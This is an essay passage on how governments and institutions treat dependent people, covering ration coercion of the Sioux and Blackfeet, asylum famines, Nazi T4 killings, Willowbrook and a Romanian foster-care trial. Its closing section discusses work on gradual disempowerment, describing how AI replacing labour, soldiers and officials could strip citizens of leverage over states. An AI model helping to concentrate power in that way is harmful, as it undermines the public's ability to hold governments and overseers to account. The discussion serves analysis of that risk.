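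Much of this harm was a side effect. The tanners presumably had no opinion about the Lakota or the Blackfeet, but their invention destroyed those nations' food supply and ended the hide trade's need for Native tanners. The army acted more deliberately. Its commanders believed Native people would never settle on reservations while there were bison to follow, and generals encouraged their troops to shoot the animals. Hunters shipped only about a tenth as many hides from the northern herd as from the southern one, and Feir and colleagues suggest that soldiers may have killed many of the northern animals without meaning to sell them. The treaties gave Native nations a right to the herds, and the government did not enforce it.

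People who had lost the bison could not easily leave to find another living. They generally needed permission from the Indian agent, the federal official in charge of the reservation, and agents discouraged departures. Ranching would have suited many of them, but agents resisted it and few people could borrow the money to start. The government backed farming, but most of these nations had little experience of it and the land was often too dry. They were left to rely on rations, which the agent handed out.

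### Food as a lever

An 1868 treaty reserved the Black Hills, in what is now South Dakota, for the Sioux, who include the Lakota. It also required three-quarters of the adult men to approve any sale of land. Prospectors then found gold in the hills. In August 1876, two months after Lakota and Cheyenne fighters destroyed George Custer's command at the Little Bighorn, Congress ruled that the Sioux would get no more food unless they gave the hills up. Commissioners took these terms around the reservation agencies and collected signatures from about a tenth of the men. Congress took the hills anyway. (The Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that the Sioux were owed compensation, which they have refused to accept in place of the land.)

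In exchange the government promised daily rations, with conditions. Where it had provided a school, children between six and fourteen would get no food unless they attended regularly. Families on land fit for farming would have to work for their rations. In 1893 Congress let the Interior Department withhold rations from parents on any reservation if they kept their children out of school, though it soon forbade agents to use food to get children sent away from the reservation.

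The promised food was less dependable than the conditions attached to it. In 1881 the Commissioner of Indian Affairs, who ran the federal Indian Office, calculated that the rations owed to about 25,000 Sioux would cost more than $1.25 million a year. Congress had voted $1 million, which was also supposed to pay for schools and farming.

A ration system gives whoever runs it an unusually cheap way to control the people who depend on it. Fighting the Lakota in 1876 had led to deaths and cost a great deal of money, whereas withholding flour saved money. The people who depended on rations had nothing comparable to withhold, since the government did not want their labour and had already taken most of what they could sell.

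### The Blackfeet starvation winter

The Piegan, the southernmost of the Blackfoot nations, lived on a reservation in northern Montana, where the government called them the Blackfeet. About 2,500 of them depended on the agency there in the winter of 1883–84, and hundreds starved.

Officials had more than two years' warning. In September 1881 Colonel Thomas Ruger, who commanded the army in Montana, wrote that the supplies were entirely inadequate for the coming winter and that the reservation's game could not make up the difference. The nearest good hunting was about 25 days' journey away, across land that ranchers had occupied. Ruger added that stock-owners were organising to keep Native hunters off the ranges and that some would not hesitate to start a fight. He asked for at least $15,000 more for food. The Commissioner of Indian Affairs printed the letter in his annual report and supported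 the request.

In 1883 the Blackfeet's agent proposed that they cut some of the reservation's pine and trade the lumber for provisions. The law did not allow it, and the Indian Office let him write to friends in the East for donations instead. By then, according to the Commissioner of Indian Affairs, the year's appropriation came to less than an ounce of beef a day for each person, with hardly more flour. The Commissioner called the timber law "absurd to the last degree". In the same passage he worried that the hungry Blackfeet would kill the government's cattle, which he wanted to keep for breeding.

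The Blackfeet had timber they could not sell and good grass that other people's cattle were eating. According to Juneau and Juneau (2014), a history of the tribe that draws on agency correspondence, the agent reported that one company had 12,000 cattle on the reservation. The Blackfeet's dependence came partly from losing the bison and partly from the custodian's rules.

The Indian Rights Association's *The Action of Congress in Regard to the Piegan Indians of Montana*, a reform group's pamphlet from January 1885, describes how Congress underfunded food and clothing for about 14,000 people at several northern agencies. The Interior Department had asked for $260,000 for the year ending in June 1884, but Congress gave $176,000, three months late. Even the department's full request was based on game being as plentiful as before, but the game vanished, and frost and drought killed the crops.

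When the department asked for another $138,000, an inspector who had just come from the reservations told a House subcommittee what he had seen. The next day its chairman, John Ellis of Louisiana, proposed $50,000. The Senate doubled that to $100,000. Ellis then wrongly assured the House that his subcommittee had already given the Indian Office every dollar it wanted, and the House rejected the larger sum. About two months passed between the first warnings of that session and the vote for $100,000. Wagons still had to haul the food 150 miles or more over roads that were either frozen or hub-deep in mud.

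A new agent, Major Allen, had arrived during the winter and was issuing one-seventh rations. The writer George Bird Grinnell, who knew Allen and the Piegan well, recorded Allen's account, which appears in Access Genealogy's *Blackfeet of Today*. Allen visited 23 homes in one day to see what people were eating. The only food he found was a rabbit boiling for a starving child in one home and a steer's hoof in another. A group of chiefs asked him to hand out everything in the storehouse at once so that people could eat one full meal before they died. He showed them how little there was and promised that they could help themselves if the wagons did not come by a certain day.

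Estimates of the dead differ. Charles Painter, the Indian Rights Association's representative, estimated about 400 deaths, roughly one person in six. The agent told Painter of issuing four to six burial boxes a day for a time. Grinnell reported a record of 400 to 500 deaths, which covered only people buried in coffins near the agency. He guessed that nearly as many had died in outlying camps and concluded that the famine killed between a quarter and a third of the tribe. The Blackfeet Nation's marker at the burial ridge, transcribed in the Historical Marker Database's *Ghost Ridge*, gives more than 600. The true figure was probably above Painter's, because his seems to come from the agency, but Grinnell admitted that his own upper estimate was partly conjecture. According to Juneau and Juneau, the Indian Office asked in November 1884 for the "death sticks" on which the camps had notched their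 dead.

Grinnell blamed a false report that the Blackfeet were almost self-supporting. The report may have misled some people in Washington, but the Commissioner had been publishing the opposite since 1881. The Commissioner blamed Congress for the delay and the cuts. No single official had to decide that the Blackfeet should starve. A clerk applied the timber law, a subcommittee trimmed an estimate, and the House believed its chairman, and each could blame someone else.

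### Who got fed

Congress was more generous to the Sioux. It provided $1 million for them for fiscal year 1882, about $40 a head, but $176,000 for the northern agencies two years later, less than $13 a head. The gap partly reflects the mistaken belief that the northern nations could still hunt. But the Sioux also had a written agreement that specified their rations, and they had recently beaten the army in battle.

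Officials elsewhere warned of trouble when they asked for food. In 1885 the agent for the Southern Utes in Colorado warned that hungry people would leave the reservation and commit "depredations" (raids on settlers' property). The Commissioner of Indian Affairs reported that the War Department also insisted on more beef and flour. By contrast, when ranchers near the Blackfeet claimed to fear an attack, an army captain replied that the idea of "those poor starved and unarmed wretches" going to war was laughable. He meant to calm the ranchers, and he was right. The Commissioner later praised the Blackfeet for committing so few crimes while they starved, but their good behaviour hadn't brought the food any sooner.

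Publicity did work, a year late. In the autumn of 1884 Painter found that the agency's food would run out by the end of March, long before wagons could get through again. In December a delegation from the Indian Rights Association asked Ellis for $50,000. He called the previous winter's starvation an "infamy" and promised to act once the paperwork arrived. When it did, he refused. He asked what had happened to the earlier money, pointed out that he had already paid for irrigation ditches, and complained that the Indians had "rather too many friends about here".

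The Association sent its letters to newspapers and urged people to write to Congress. On January 6, 1885, the House approved the money unanimously and without debate, and the Senate followed the next day. Congress would pay a small sum to stop people from starving when somebody drew its attention to them, which is hard to reconcile with hatred and suggests that the weight *a* in the earlier formula was slightly above zero. The year before, a weight that small had not been enough to make Congress read an estimate carefully.

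### Canada's ration policy

Cree negotiators foresaw a famine, and in 1876 they insisted that Treaty 6, which covered much of what is now central Saskatchewan and Alberta, promise help in a general famine. James Daschuk's *Clearing the Plains* (2013) describes how Canada then used food to clear people from the path of its transcontinental railway. Officials withheld rations from people who stayed in the Cypress Hills, where several bands hoped to settle near one another, and fed those who moved to the reserves chosen for them. The Cree leader Big Bear had refused to sign the treaty for six years because he wanted better terms. He signed in December 1882, when his followers were starving.

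People on the reserves were hungry too. Daschuk describes food rotting in storehouses while agents held it back, and links prolonged malnutrition to the tuberculosis that killed many in the following years. The prime minister, John A. Macdonald, told Parliament in 1882 that his agents were saving money by "refusing food until the Indians are on the verge of starvation". He was answering opposition complaints that he was spending too much.

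Canada fought fewer wars against Indigenous nations than the United States did, and its mounted police were better at keeping whisky traders away. But its record on food is worse in one respect. The Blackfeet in Montana starved mainly because Congress was careless and mean, whereas officials in Saskatchewan had some of the food on hand and used hunger to coerce people.

### Decisions made for people's own good

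The reformers who saved the Blackfeet from a second famine also had firm ideas about what the Blackfeet should become. That same day they asked Ellis to have every Native child placed in school immediately, at $175 per pupil for the best industrial boarding schools. General Samuel Armstrong, a member of the delegation, ran such a school in Virginia. The reformers also wanted better pay for the judges of the new courts of Indian offences, and they told Congress that they "heartily approve" of gradually reducing rations, so long as people first had a fair chance to support themselves.

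The courts enforced the Code of Indian Offenses, which the Indian Office issued in 1883. The judges were Native men chosen by the agent. The code banned the sun dance and other ceremonies, plural marriage, many healers' practices, and the destruction of property in mourning. A person convicted of dancing could lose up to ten days' rations for a first offense, and could lose up to thirty days' rations or be held in the agency jail for a second. Some communities moved their dances to the Fourth of July, when it was awkward for an agent to object.

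Boarding schools took children away from their families to teach them English, Christianity and manual work, and usually punished them for speaking their own languages. In 2022 the Interior Department published its first full investigation, which identified 408 schools that the federal government had run or supported between 1819 and 1969, and more than 500 deaths. The final report raised these figures to 417 schools and at least 973 children who died, according to an extract in Turtle Talk's *Assistant Secretary Releases Volume II of the Boarding School Report* (2024). It also identified 1,025 other institutions that fell outside the investigation's definition but served similar aims. The department called for billions of dollars in spending on recovery (Carrillo, 2024, *Interior Dept. concludes 3-year probe of Indian boarding schools*).

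The death counts are minimums because they depend on surviving records, and schools often sent sick children home and might never have recorded their deaths there. The Washington Post found 3,104 deaths in its own search, published in December 2024. It would be more informative to compare the schools' death rate with the rate on reservations, where tuberculosis was also common, but the totals alone are not enough to do that.

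Many of the same reformers supported allotment, the division of reservations into private farms. The 1887 law was named for Senator Henry Dawes, who had offered to hurry the famine money through the Senate. It generally offered 160 acres to the head of a family and less to others, and let the government sell the remaining land. Its supporters believed owning a farm would make people independent and protect them from further seizures. Native nations held about 138 million acres in 1887 and about 48 million in 1934, when Congress ended the policy. Most of the lost land was "surplus" that went to settlers, and owners sold or lost much of the rest after the government lifted restrictions on their plots. In 1903, in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock*, the Supreme Court let Congress impose sales of surplus land even where a treaty required consent.

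Officials had heard that small farms would not work everywhere. Grinnell wrote that crops on the Blackfeet reservation succeeded no more than once in four or five years. In a report included in Access Genealogy's *Blackfeet Reservation*, a special agent said that allotment there would be useless without grazing land as well. A custodian concerned only with people's welfare would have wanted to know whether the policy was working and stopped well before they had lost almost two-thirds of their land. But Congress was also hearing from settlers, who were getting the land they wanted. When people could support a law either out of care that overrides others' wishes or out of a desire for their land, it is very difficult to tell which motive is responsible for it.

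The care could be sincere. Grinnell got a corrupt agent dismissed, carried the chiefs' complaints to Washington and persuaded the Indian Office to buy the Piegan breeding cattle, which did well. He also wrote that he talked to the Piegan "just as if they were so many children". One man who lived 25 miles from the agency told him that collecting food took nearly three days of every week, and asked for a storehouse closer to home. Grinnell questioned him about the cost until he agreed that he would rather have cows, which may have been true. The money was the tribe's own, from a sale of its land, but the tribe had no vote on how to spend it.

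### Measuring the loss of the bison

Feir and colleagues tried to measure how losing the bison affected people, separately from everything else happening to Native nations. They counted a nation as exposed if its territory overlapped the area of the rapid slaughter and bison had been one of its main foods. The Mandan lived in the middle of bison country but mostly farmed, so classifying nations by territory alone would have wrongly counted them as exposed. Feir and colleagues compared the exposed nations with nations that had never relied on bison.

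Their best evidence is height, which partly reflects how well people eat as children. Between 1888 and 1903 the anthropologist Franz Boas and his team measured thousands of Native people of all ages. The study uses nearly 9,000 of them and compares two changes:

(*B*₁ − *B*₀) − (*N*₁ − *N*₀)

*B* is average height in the bison nations and *N* is average height in the others. 0 and 1 stand for people born before and after the bison ran out. Subtracting the change in *N* from the change in *B* removes anything that affected both groups equally. The dividing line is 1886 rather than 1883 because pemmican could last three years.

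Before the slaughter, people in the bison nations were about 2.7 cm taller than the comparison group and among the tallest in the world. Afterwards, that advantage shrank by two to three centimetres and nearly disappeared. The method assumes that heights in the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, as they roughly did before 1870. When the researchers split people into five-year birth groups, the estimates became less precise, and in their preferred version the decline is significant only at the 10 percent level. Early deaths may hide part of the damage, since children who died were probably shorter than those who lived to be measured.

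The evidence on child mortality is weaker because it comes from the 1900 census, with no earlier count for comparison. After adjusting for age and geography, Feir and colleagues find that child mortality was 16 percentage points higher in the bison nations. Some other difference between the groups could account for part of that, but one would expect an effect on deaths given the heights and the accounts of famine.

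The gap has lasted, with income per person on the bison nations' reservations averaging about 25 percent less than on the others from 1945 to the late 2010s. Access to credit explains some of the difference. Bison nations with banks closer to them in 1870 were better able to move or take up new kinds of work, and their incomes later caught up more. Allotment, farm productivity and forms of self-government do not explain the gap.

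The study's results show what happened when one group of wards lost its independent food supply, and how hard it was to recover without money or freedom to move. They do not measure how much confinement or rule by agents harmed Native people in general, because both groups in the study lived under the same government and most people in both lived on reservations.

### Killing, coercion and neglect

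The Piegan had also experienced deliberate killing. In January 1870 soldiers looking for a different group attacked a sleeping camp on the Marias River and killed 173 people, most of them women, children and old men, according to Flathead Beacon's *Remembering the Marias Massacre* (2020). Fourteen years later at least twice as many Piegan died of neglect in one winter, though no soldiers were involved and several officers tried to help.

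What could protect a population depends on which of these it faces. The soldiers on the Marias meant to kill people, so evidence that people would die could not have stopped them. Officials used food as leverage to get the Black Hills, so people could avoid the threat by giving up the land, at least until the next demand. Neglect left the Blackfeet with nothing to concede. They had already obeyed the law, dug the ditches and built the houses, and they needed somebody with influence to pay attention.

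The categories also overlap, because neglect makes coercion easier. A hungry nation will accept a low price. In 1887, three years after the famine, the Blackfeet and their neighbours agreed to sell a huge area of northern Montana, and the Blackfeet's share was $150,000 a year for ten years. They had reasons to want the deal, including the cattle it eventually paid for, but they were bargaining with the government that controlled their food.

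Native nations resisted and negotiated throughout, sometimes successfully. In 1895 the army imprisoned 19 Hopi men on Alcatraz for opposing the government's plans for their land and their children's schooling. The Lakota made good use of the rule that three-quarters of the men had to approve a sale. In 1883 the Commissioner was trying to show that he had the 3,462 signatures he needed to break up the Great Sioux Reservation, but the Santee Sioux were refusing to sign, and Congress never ratified the agreement. In 1888 the Lakota turned down 50 cents an acre. In 1889 a new commission offered up to $1.25, spent weeks pressing people one by one, and got the signatures.

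The commissioners had assured the Lakota that signing would not affect their rations. Within weeks the government cut the Pine Ridge agency's yearly beef ration by about a million pounds, because Congress had reduced the appropriation. The next year many Lakota took up the Ghost Dance, a religious movement whose promises included the return of the bison. Ostler (1999), in *They Regard Their Passing As Wakan*, cautions that Lakota ideas about where the bison had gone varied and changed over time. Agents took the dancing for the start of an uprising and called in troops, who killed more than 200 people at Wounded Knee Creek in December 1890.

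## What happened to people kept in asylums and orphanages?

The Lakota and the Blackfeet depended on government rations, but they still had relatives, leaders and some land. People who entered an asylum or an orphanage were usually cut off from all three. One institution supplied their food, clothes, bed and doctor, and most could not leave it. Many patients worked in its kitchens, laundries and fields, so they were of some use to the institution, but hardly anyone outside needed them.

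### How care becomes processing

Erving Goffman's *Asylums* (1961) draws on a year the sociologist spent at St. Elizabeths, a large federal mental hospital in Washington. It groups mental hospitals with prisons, barracks, boarding schools and monasteries as "total institutions", where many people in the same situation live and work, cut off from wider society, under a formal routine that officials run. Most people sleep, work and play in different places, with different company and under different authorities, but Goffman observed that people in a total institution do all three in one place under one authority. They do them in large groups, on a fixed schedule, as parts of a single plan that supposedly serves the institution's official aims.

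Jones and Fowles (1984) stress in *Total institutions* that the concept is an ideal type, a simplified model against which to compare real places. No hospital is completely closed, since staff, supplies, visitors and inspectors come and go.

Staff save labour by handling patients in batches. One attendant can bathe fifty patients before breakfast if they undress together and put on interchangeable clothes, but not if each bathes when he likes. Goffman thought that some rules in any hospital exist for the comfort of the staff. He said the same of every repair shop, except that a car's owner is not usually there to see how the mechanics treat it.

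Goffman described the pressure on psychiatrists to treat what patients said as a sign of their illness. A psychiatrist who took complaints at face value became something like a jailer hearing a prisoner's grievances, rather than the doctor he had trained to be. When a Black patient objected to race relations in a partly segregated hospital, the therapist told him to ask himself why he, of all the Black patients present, had chosen that moment to bring it up. A patient who said he was sane might be told, "If you aren't sick, you wouldn't be in the hospital." If he later refused to go home, staff took that as proof of illness too. Jones and Fowles describe a related process, which Goffman called "looping", in which an inmate's attempt to defend himself becomes further evidence against him.

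Doctors could care about patients and still disregard what they asked for if they took each objection as evidence about the patient's mind rather than about the ward. In the earlier formula, this lets *b*, the weight on what people ask for, fall to zero while *a*, the weight on their welfare, stays positive.

Some treatments served the institution more than the patient. Sedatives made a ward quiet at night, so fewer staff could run it. Attendants could recommend electric shocks for patients who would not behave. Goffman also repeated, as hospital lore, stories of surgeons removing the wombs of women who became pregnant on the grounds and of dentists pulling all the teeth of patients who bit people. In these stories, the hospitals called the tooth-pulling "treatment for biting".

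Goffman mainly described one hospital, and he set out to see it as the inmates did. He paid little attention to projects there that patients ran themselves and seem to have valued. He also conceded that the presence of doctors had probably restrained the attendants, and that the medical view of patients gave some of them a claim to better treatment. His account is most convincing on how ordinary staff who are short of time come to run a place for their own convenience. It doesn't explain mass death, and the routines he described did keep people alive while supplies lasted.

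### When food ran short

In Germany, starvation and illness killed about 70,000 psychiatric patients during the First World War, according to Freis (2021), in *Central European Psychiatry*. The Allied blockade made food scarce for everyone, but patients also died in unusual numbers in countries with more food. *Extraordinary deaths of asylum inpatients during the 1914-1918 war* reports that the annual death rate in British asylums rose from 12.1 percent in 1915 to more than 20 percent in 1918, then returned to its earlier level. The loss of male nurses to the army does not explain the rise, because female patients, who had female nurses, died too. In occupied Belgium, *Deadly Vulnerabilities* puts the overall toll at 23 percent of asylum residents. At Le Mans in France, 350 patients, or 40 percent of the asylum's population, died in the year from June 1918, according to DicoPolHiS's *Excess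 mortality in psychiatric hospitals*.

The best-documented famine came in the next war. The historian Isabelle von Bueltzingsloewen, in *Mass Murder of People with Disabilities and the Holocaust* (Bailer and Wetzel, eds., 2019), puts deaths from starvation in French psychiatric hospitals under German occupation at 45,000. Historians reach such figures by comparing recorded deaths with pre-war rates. According to a report to the French government, *Mission sur le drame que les personnes handicapées mentales ou malades psychiques* (Azéma, 2015), the hospitals recorded 78,287 deaths from 1940 to 1945, at least 43,000 more than pre-war rates would predict. *The Impact of War and Occupation in Psychiatric Hospitals in France* (Legg, 2017) gives national death rates of 3 to 10 percent a year before the occupation and more than 30 percent in some hospitals during it.

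At the start of rationing, psychiatric patients were entitled to the same rations as patients in general hospitals. But no one could live on the official ration alone. In the third quarter of 1942 it provided a working adult with about 1,430 calories a day, when nutritionists thought people needed 2,200 on average. Those who could made up the difference with black-market food, rabbits and parcels from relatives in the country. A patient locked in an asylum, with no money and no visitors, had only the ration.

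French prisons had shortages similar to those in the asylums but fewer deaths by starvation, partly because prisoners could run their own black market. Solidarity movements also helped political prisoners and people in internment camps. But many psychiatric patients had lost touch with their families, and the charities did not count them as war victims.

Most of the hospitals had vegetable gardens, and some had farms. These should have protected patients, but staff took some of the produce and official food. Administrators found it hard to recruit anyone for such heavy work and often tolerated the theft. Evacuations from other hospitals also doubled or tripled the number of patients at some hospitals. Hospitals near big cities suffered most, while doctors in the countryside could more easily bargain with farmers.

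Azéma describes two patients whose fates differed mainly because of who knew them. The writer Antonin Artaud was going hungry in a hospital near Paris. His mother sent parcels, and the poet Robert Desnos persuaded Gaston Ferdière, a psychiatrist at Rodez in the rural south, to take him in. Ferdière bought food on the black market for his patients, and Artaud quickly regained 13 kilograms. The painter Séraphine Louis had no such help. She died in 1942 in the asylum at Clermont-de-l'Oise, one of more than 3,000 patients who died there during the war.

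### What an extra 220 calories did

Psychiatrists were best placed to object, but France had only 207 of them among 27,000 doctors, and some had as many as 800 patients each. Many were slow to accept that their patients were starving, and they handed out vitamins, which did little good. In the autumn of 1941 a group of them began to press the government for food. In March 1942 the health minister, Serge Huard, replied that extra rations were only for the active part of the population, "children and workers".

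The psychiatrists raised the matter again at their congress in October, and on December 4 the government gave way. Its directive gave every psychiatric patient the food supplement that workers got in factory canteens, which included a kilogram of potatoes and 250 grams of pasta a week. The supplement added about 220 calories a day, about as much as three slices of bread. A quarter of the patients in each hospital also got extra meat and fat, a diet that officials usually reserved for people with tuberculosis.

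At Maison-Blanche, a hospital near Paris, the death rate fell from 29.4 percent in 1942 to 18 percent in 1943. It might have fallen somewhat anyway, since many of the frailest patients were already dead. But deaths dropped in most of the hospitals at about the same time, and even a psychiatrist who was very hostile to the government admitted that the directive had eased the famine. The rate was still far above its pre-war level, and deaths rose again in 1944, when the fighting disrupted supplies.

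It isn't clear why the government changed its mind. Von Bueltzingsloewen credits the psychiatrists. Azéma found no record of the reasons and suggests that Hélène Sérieux may have had some influence. She was a hospital doctor, a psychiatrist's daughter, and the wife of the minister who signed the directive. In February 1943, a member of the Academy of Medicine objected that the extra food was unjustified.

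### Did the French government want the patients to die?

In a 1987 book, the psychiatrist Max Lafont called the deaths a "gentle extermination" by the Vichy regime, which governed France in collaboration with Germany. Another psychiatrist, Patrick Lemoine, later suggested that orders might have come from the German killing programme. Von Bueltzingsloewen then searched the archives and found no plan. She held the regime guilty mainly of yielding to German demands for food. In 1942 and 1943, nearly a quarter of French meat and 17 percent of bread grain went to Germany or to its troops in France.

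Azéma agrees with her, and a demographic study, *Mortality of psychiatric inpatients in France during World War II* (2009), calls the extermination thesis proven false. Armand Ajzenberg, a campaigner who rejects her conclusions, replies that a government can abandon people to death without writing it down. That is true, but the government sent the patients potatoes, which it would hardly have done if it had wanted them dead.

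The regime was less passive than the word "neglect" suggests. By March 1942 doctors were asking for food because patients were starving, and a minister told them that other people came first. He could have said this without wanting anyone to die. The old and disabled people in France's hospices got smaller ration supplements than the psychiatric patients did. About 50,000 of them starved to death, and few people have campaigned over their deaths.

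### From neglect to killing

German officials went much further. In 1920, soon after the first asylum famine, the jurist Karl Binding and the psychiatrist Alfred Hoche published a short book arguing for killing people whose lives they judged worthless. Hoche estimated that keeping each patient he called an "idiot" cost 1,300 marks a year. The Nazi government later set schoolchildren arithmetic problems about such costs.

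In the autumn of 1939 Hitler signed a note authorising doctors to grant incurable patients a "mercy death", and backdated it to the first day of the war. The killing programme was named T4 after its address, Tiergartenstraße 4 in Berlin. Its headquarters was attached to Hitler's own chancellery and set up six killing facilities, according to Böhm's *The 'Euthanasia'-Killing Facility Pirna-Sonnenstein in Saxony and the Murder of Mentally Ill*.

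Officials of T4, the Nazi programme for killing psychiatric patients and disabled people, set a target using a crude ratio. They assumed that of every 1,000 Germans, ten needed psychiatric care, five were in institutions and one should die, which came to between 65,000 and 70,000 people. Hospitals filled in a form for each patient covering diagnosis, length of stay, visitors and work. Doctors in Berlin marked the forms to decide who would die, usually without seeing the patients. Those who did useful work were much more likely to survive. By August 1941 T4 had gassed about 70,000 people, and a statistician calculated how much of each food their deaths would save over ten years.

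That month Hitler suspended the gassings after Clemens von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, denounced the killings from the pulpit. T4 had also roughly reached its target by then, so it's hard to know how much the protest achieved. Doctors and nurses continued killing patients in ordinary hospitals by drugging and starving them, and the death toll for the whole war exceeded 200,000.

On November 17, 1942, the Bavarian interior ministry met the directors of the region's mental hospitals. *Life Unworthy of Life*, from Robert Jay Lifton's history of the Nazi doctors, reports that the health commissioner asked them to put "hopelessly ill" patients on a special diet that would starve them. Several directors were hesitant, but Hermann Pfannmüller was not, and he told the meeting he had once grabbed a slice of bread from a nurse who wanted to give it to a patient. The ministry soon ordered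 hospitals to give better food to some patients, including those who did useful work, children who could be educated, and war casualties.

The French supplement came 17 days after that meeting. In both countries the public thought little of psychiatric patients, and officials regarded them as a burden. France was much hungrier than Germany, so scarcity cannot explain why the French government added food while the German government took it away. Germany also saved very little food. *Wild Euthanasia*, from the same history, points out that these patients were too few for their deaths to make much difference to the nation's diet.

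Von Bueltzingsloewen emphasises the role of doctors. Extreme eugenics, the belief that a nation should rid itself of people with supposedly bad heredity, had wide support in German medicine and few advocates in France. Most German hospital psychiatrists took part in the killing or at least consented to it, whereas no French psychiatrist used the occupation to call for euthanasia. But German psychiatrists had held such views for years without running a killing programme. Hitler's note gave them permission, and T4 gave them an organisation to find and kill patients. The war helped to hide the killing and provided a use for the empty beds.

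T4's financial accounts look like the work of an indifferent optimizer. If a patient's life counts for nothing, even saving the price of some margarine is a reason to end it. A purely indifferent custodian could reproduce that reasoning, but not the programme's treatment of patients as a danger to the race, which is closer to malice.

### Willowbrook

Willowbrook State School, on Staten Island in New York City, shows how bad conditions can get in a rich country at peace. New York opened it in 1947 for children and adults with intellectual disabilities. The state had built it for about 4,000 residents, but more than 6,000 lived there by the mid-1960s. One attendant might look after dozens of children, many of whom could not feed or clean themselves. Hepatitis spread constantly because it passes easily through faeces.

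From 1956 Saul Krugman, a paediatrician at New York University, deliberately infected children newly admitted to Willowbrook with hepatitis. He had their parents' written consent, and he argued that nearly all the children would have caught it on the wards anyway. But in 1964 Willowbrook stopped taking ordinary admissions while the research unit still had places. Parents who could not cope at home then had to choose between the experiment and the waiting list, so it is hard to call their consent free.

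The research helped show that there are two main kinds of infectious hepatitis, now called A and B, and contributed to a vaccine. It also made these children useful to the researchers, who gave them the virus and housed them in a cleaner and better-staffed ward than other residents had. Krugman could reasonably say that they were better off there than on the main wards, but only because the state had let the main wards get so bad.

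Senator Robert Kennedy visited Willowbrook in 1965 and publicly compared it to a snake pit, but little changed. Willowbrook later dismissed a doctor, Michael Wilkins, after he urged parents to organise. Wilkins still had a key, and soon afterwards, in January 1972, he used it to let in the television reporter Geraldo Rivera. Rivera's film showed naked and filthy children crouching on the floors of dark, crowded rooms. Parents sued the state that spring.

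In 1975 the state signed a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. The decree set standards for staffing, space and treatment, and required the state to cut Willowbrook to no more than 250 residents within six years, mostly by moving people to small homes in ordinary neighbourhoods. The state missed the deadline, and in 1980 the legislature stopped paying for the panel monitoring its progress. Willowbrook closed in 1987. Many former residents did much better in small homes, though some suffered abuse there too.

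Television got the public's attention, as newspapers had for the Blackfeet, but the court order mattered for longer because it still bound the state after viewers had lost interest.

### What the Bucharest children lacked

Willowbrook's residents lacked nearly everything, so we cannot tell from their case which shortages did the damage. A trial in Romania comes closer to answering that. In 1966 the country's communist government banned most abortions because it wanted more workers. Parents who could not support the resulting children left many of them with the state, and by 1989 more than 100,000 were living in institutions. The infants had food, shelter and a cot, but little company. *Attachment Styles in Children Living in Alternative Care* gives a ratio of about 12 children to each caregiver, and *Normalization of EEG activity among previously institutionalized children placed into foster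 care* describes rigid schedules and long periods alone as common in such places.

Children in institutions usually do worse than adopted children, but families may choose healthier children to adopt. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project avoided this problem by assigning children at random. In 2001 its researchers recruited 136 children from the city's six institutions for young children, at an average age of 22 months, excluding those with conditions such as fetal alcohol syndrome. The researchers drew names from a hat, according to *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment*. Half of the children went to foster families the project had recruited and trained, and half stayed in ordinary care. The researchers also followed 72 children who had always lived with their own families.

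*Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* notes that Bucharest had almost no good foster homes when the trial began. The researchers did not stop any child from leaving an institution when a place came up elsewhere. If good foster homes had been available, leaving 68 children in institutions for the sake of a comparison would be very hard to justify.

At three and a half, the foster children scored about 86 on a test of mental development, compared with 77 for those in ordinary care and 103 for children who had never lived in an institution. The gap was larger for attachment, which researchers judge by watching how a child uses a caregiver for comfort, for instance after a short separation. They rated 49 percent of the foster children as securely attached, compared with 18 percent of those in ordinary care and 65 percent of those raised at home.

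Age at placement seemed to matter a lot. Children who entered foster care before 18 months averaged about 94 on the test, and those who entered after age two averaged about 80. However, the drawing of names determined only who got a foster family. The age at which a child moved depended mostly on how old the child was when the study began. The groups were also small, with 9 to 22 children in each. The trial is therefore strong evidence that foster care helped, but weaker evidence for any particular age cut-off, which also varied by outcome.

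At 18, the young people assigned to foster care still had IQs about nine points higher than the others. They were less irritable as adolescents, and by about age 12 the electrical activity of their brains had become more like that of children raised at home. These comparisons may well understate the effect, because many children in the ordinary-care group later joined families too. *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* reports that by age 12 the children in the trial had spent between 4 and 100 percent of their lives in institutions. *Caregiving Quality Across Development and Secure Base Knowledge among Adolescents* reports that some foster placements broke down. The researchers also lost touch with some of the children, and *Psychosocial deprivation and receptive language ability* has test results at about 18 for only 89 of the original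 136.

Foster families gave a child steady attention, conversation, toys, the same adult every morning, and possibly better meals. The trial can't separate the effects of these changes, though the results for attachment suggest that the steady adult was important. It does show that an institution can feed and house small children and still do them serious harm. The children were too young to object, so somebody else had to measure what was wrong. In 2004 Romania passed a law against placing children under two in institutions unless they were severely disabled.

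## How do states treat people whose work and taxes they do not need?

Governments usually take better care of people they need, although Romania's government neglected children it had wanted as future workers. They build schools partly because educated workers pay more tax, and they keep soldiers healthy because sick ones cannot fight. Many political scientists think that states first granted much of what citizens get from them, including the vote, in return for labour, taxes and military service. If so, anything that makes a state less dependent on its people puts those benefits at risk.

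A variant of the earlier formula makes the idea more precise. Suppose a government is deciding whether to spend one more dollar on a citizen. The dollar would eventually bring back *r* dollars in taxes and useful work, improve the citizen's life by *w*, and make the rulers more secure in power by an amount worth *s* dollars to them. The government spends it if

*r* + *aw* + *s* > 1

where *a* is still the weight on people's welfare. Votes and the threat of revolt both act through *s*. If machines can do all the work, *r* falls to almost nothing and the citizen has to rely on *a* and *s*.

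### If AI does the work

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, distinguish two ways people keep a state working for them. They influence it on purpose, for example by voting, and they influence it because it cannot run without them. Officials interpret the rules, soldiers can refuse to fire, and most people pay their taxes without resisting. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that the second kind of influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because every state so far has depended on its people.

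AI could remove that influence in stages. As AI systems take over more work, more tax revenue comes from the profits they generate and less from wages, so the government gains less from having a skilled and healthy population. With automated weapons and surveillance, it can stop protests before they spread and no longer needs soldiers, who might mutiny. Officials rely on AI to draft and interpret laws, until few people can understand them. A government that adopts AI more slowly risks falling behind its rivals, so this could happen without anyone plotting against the public. Elections might continue, but governments would risk less by ignoring voters.

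Kulveit and colleagues object to an obvious remedy, taxing AI and sharing out the money, because people would then depend for their income on a state that no longer needed their taxes. Whoever ran the payments would have the kind of leverage that rations gave the US government over the Sioux.

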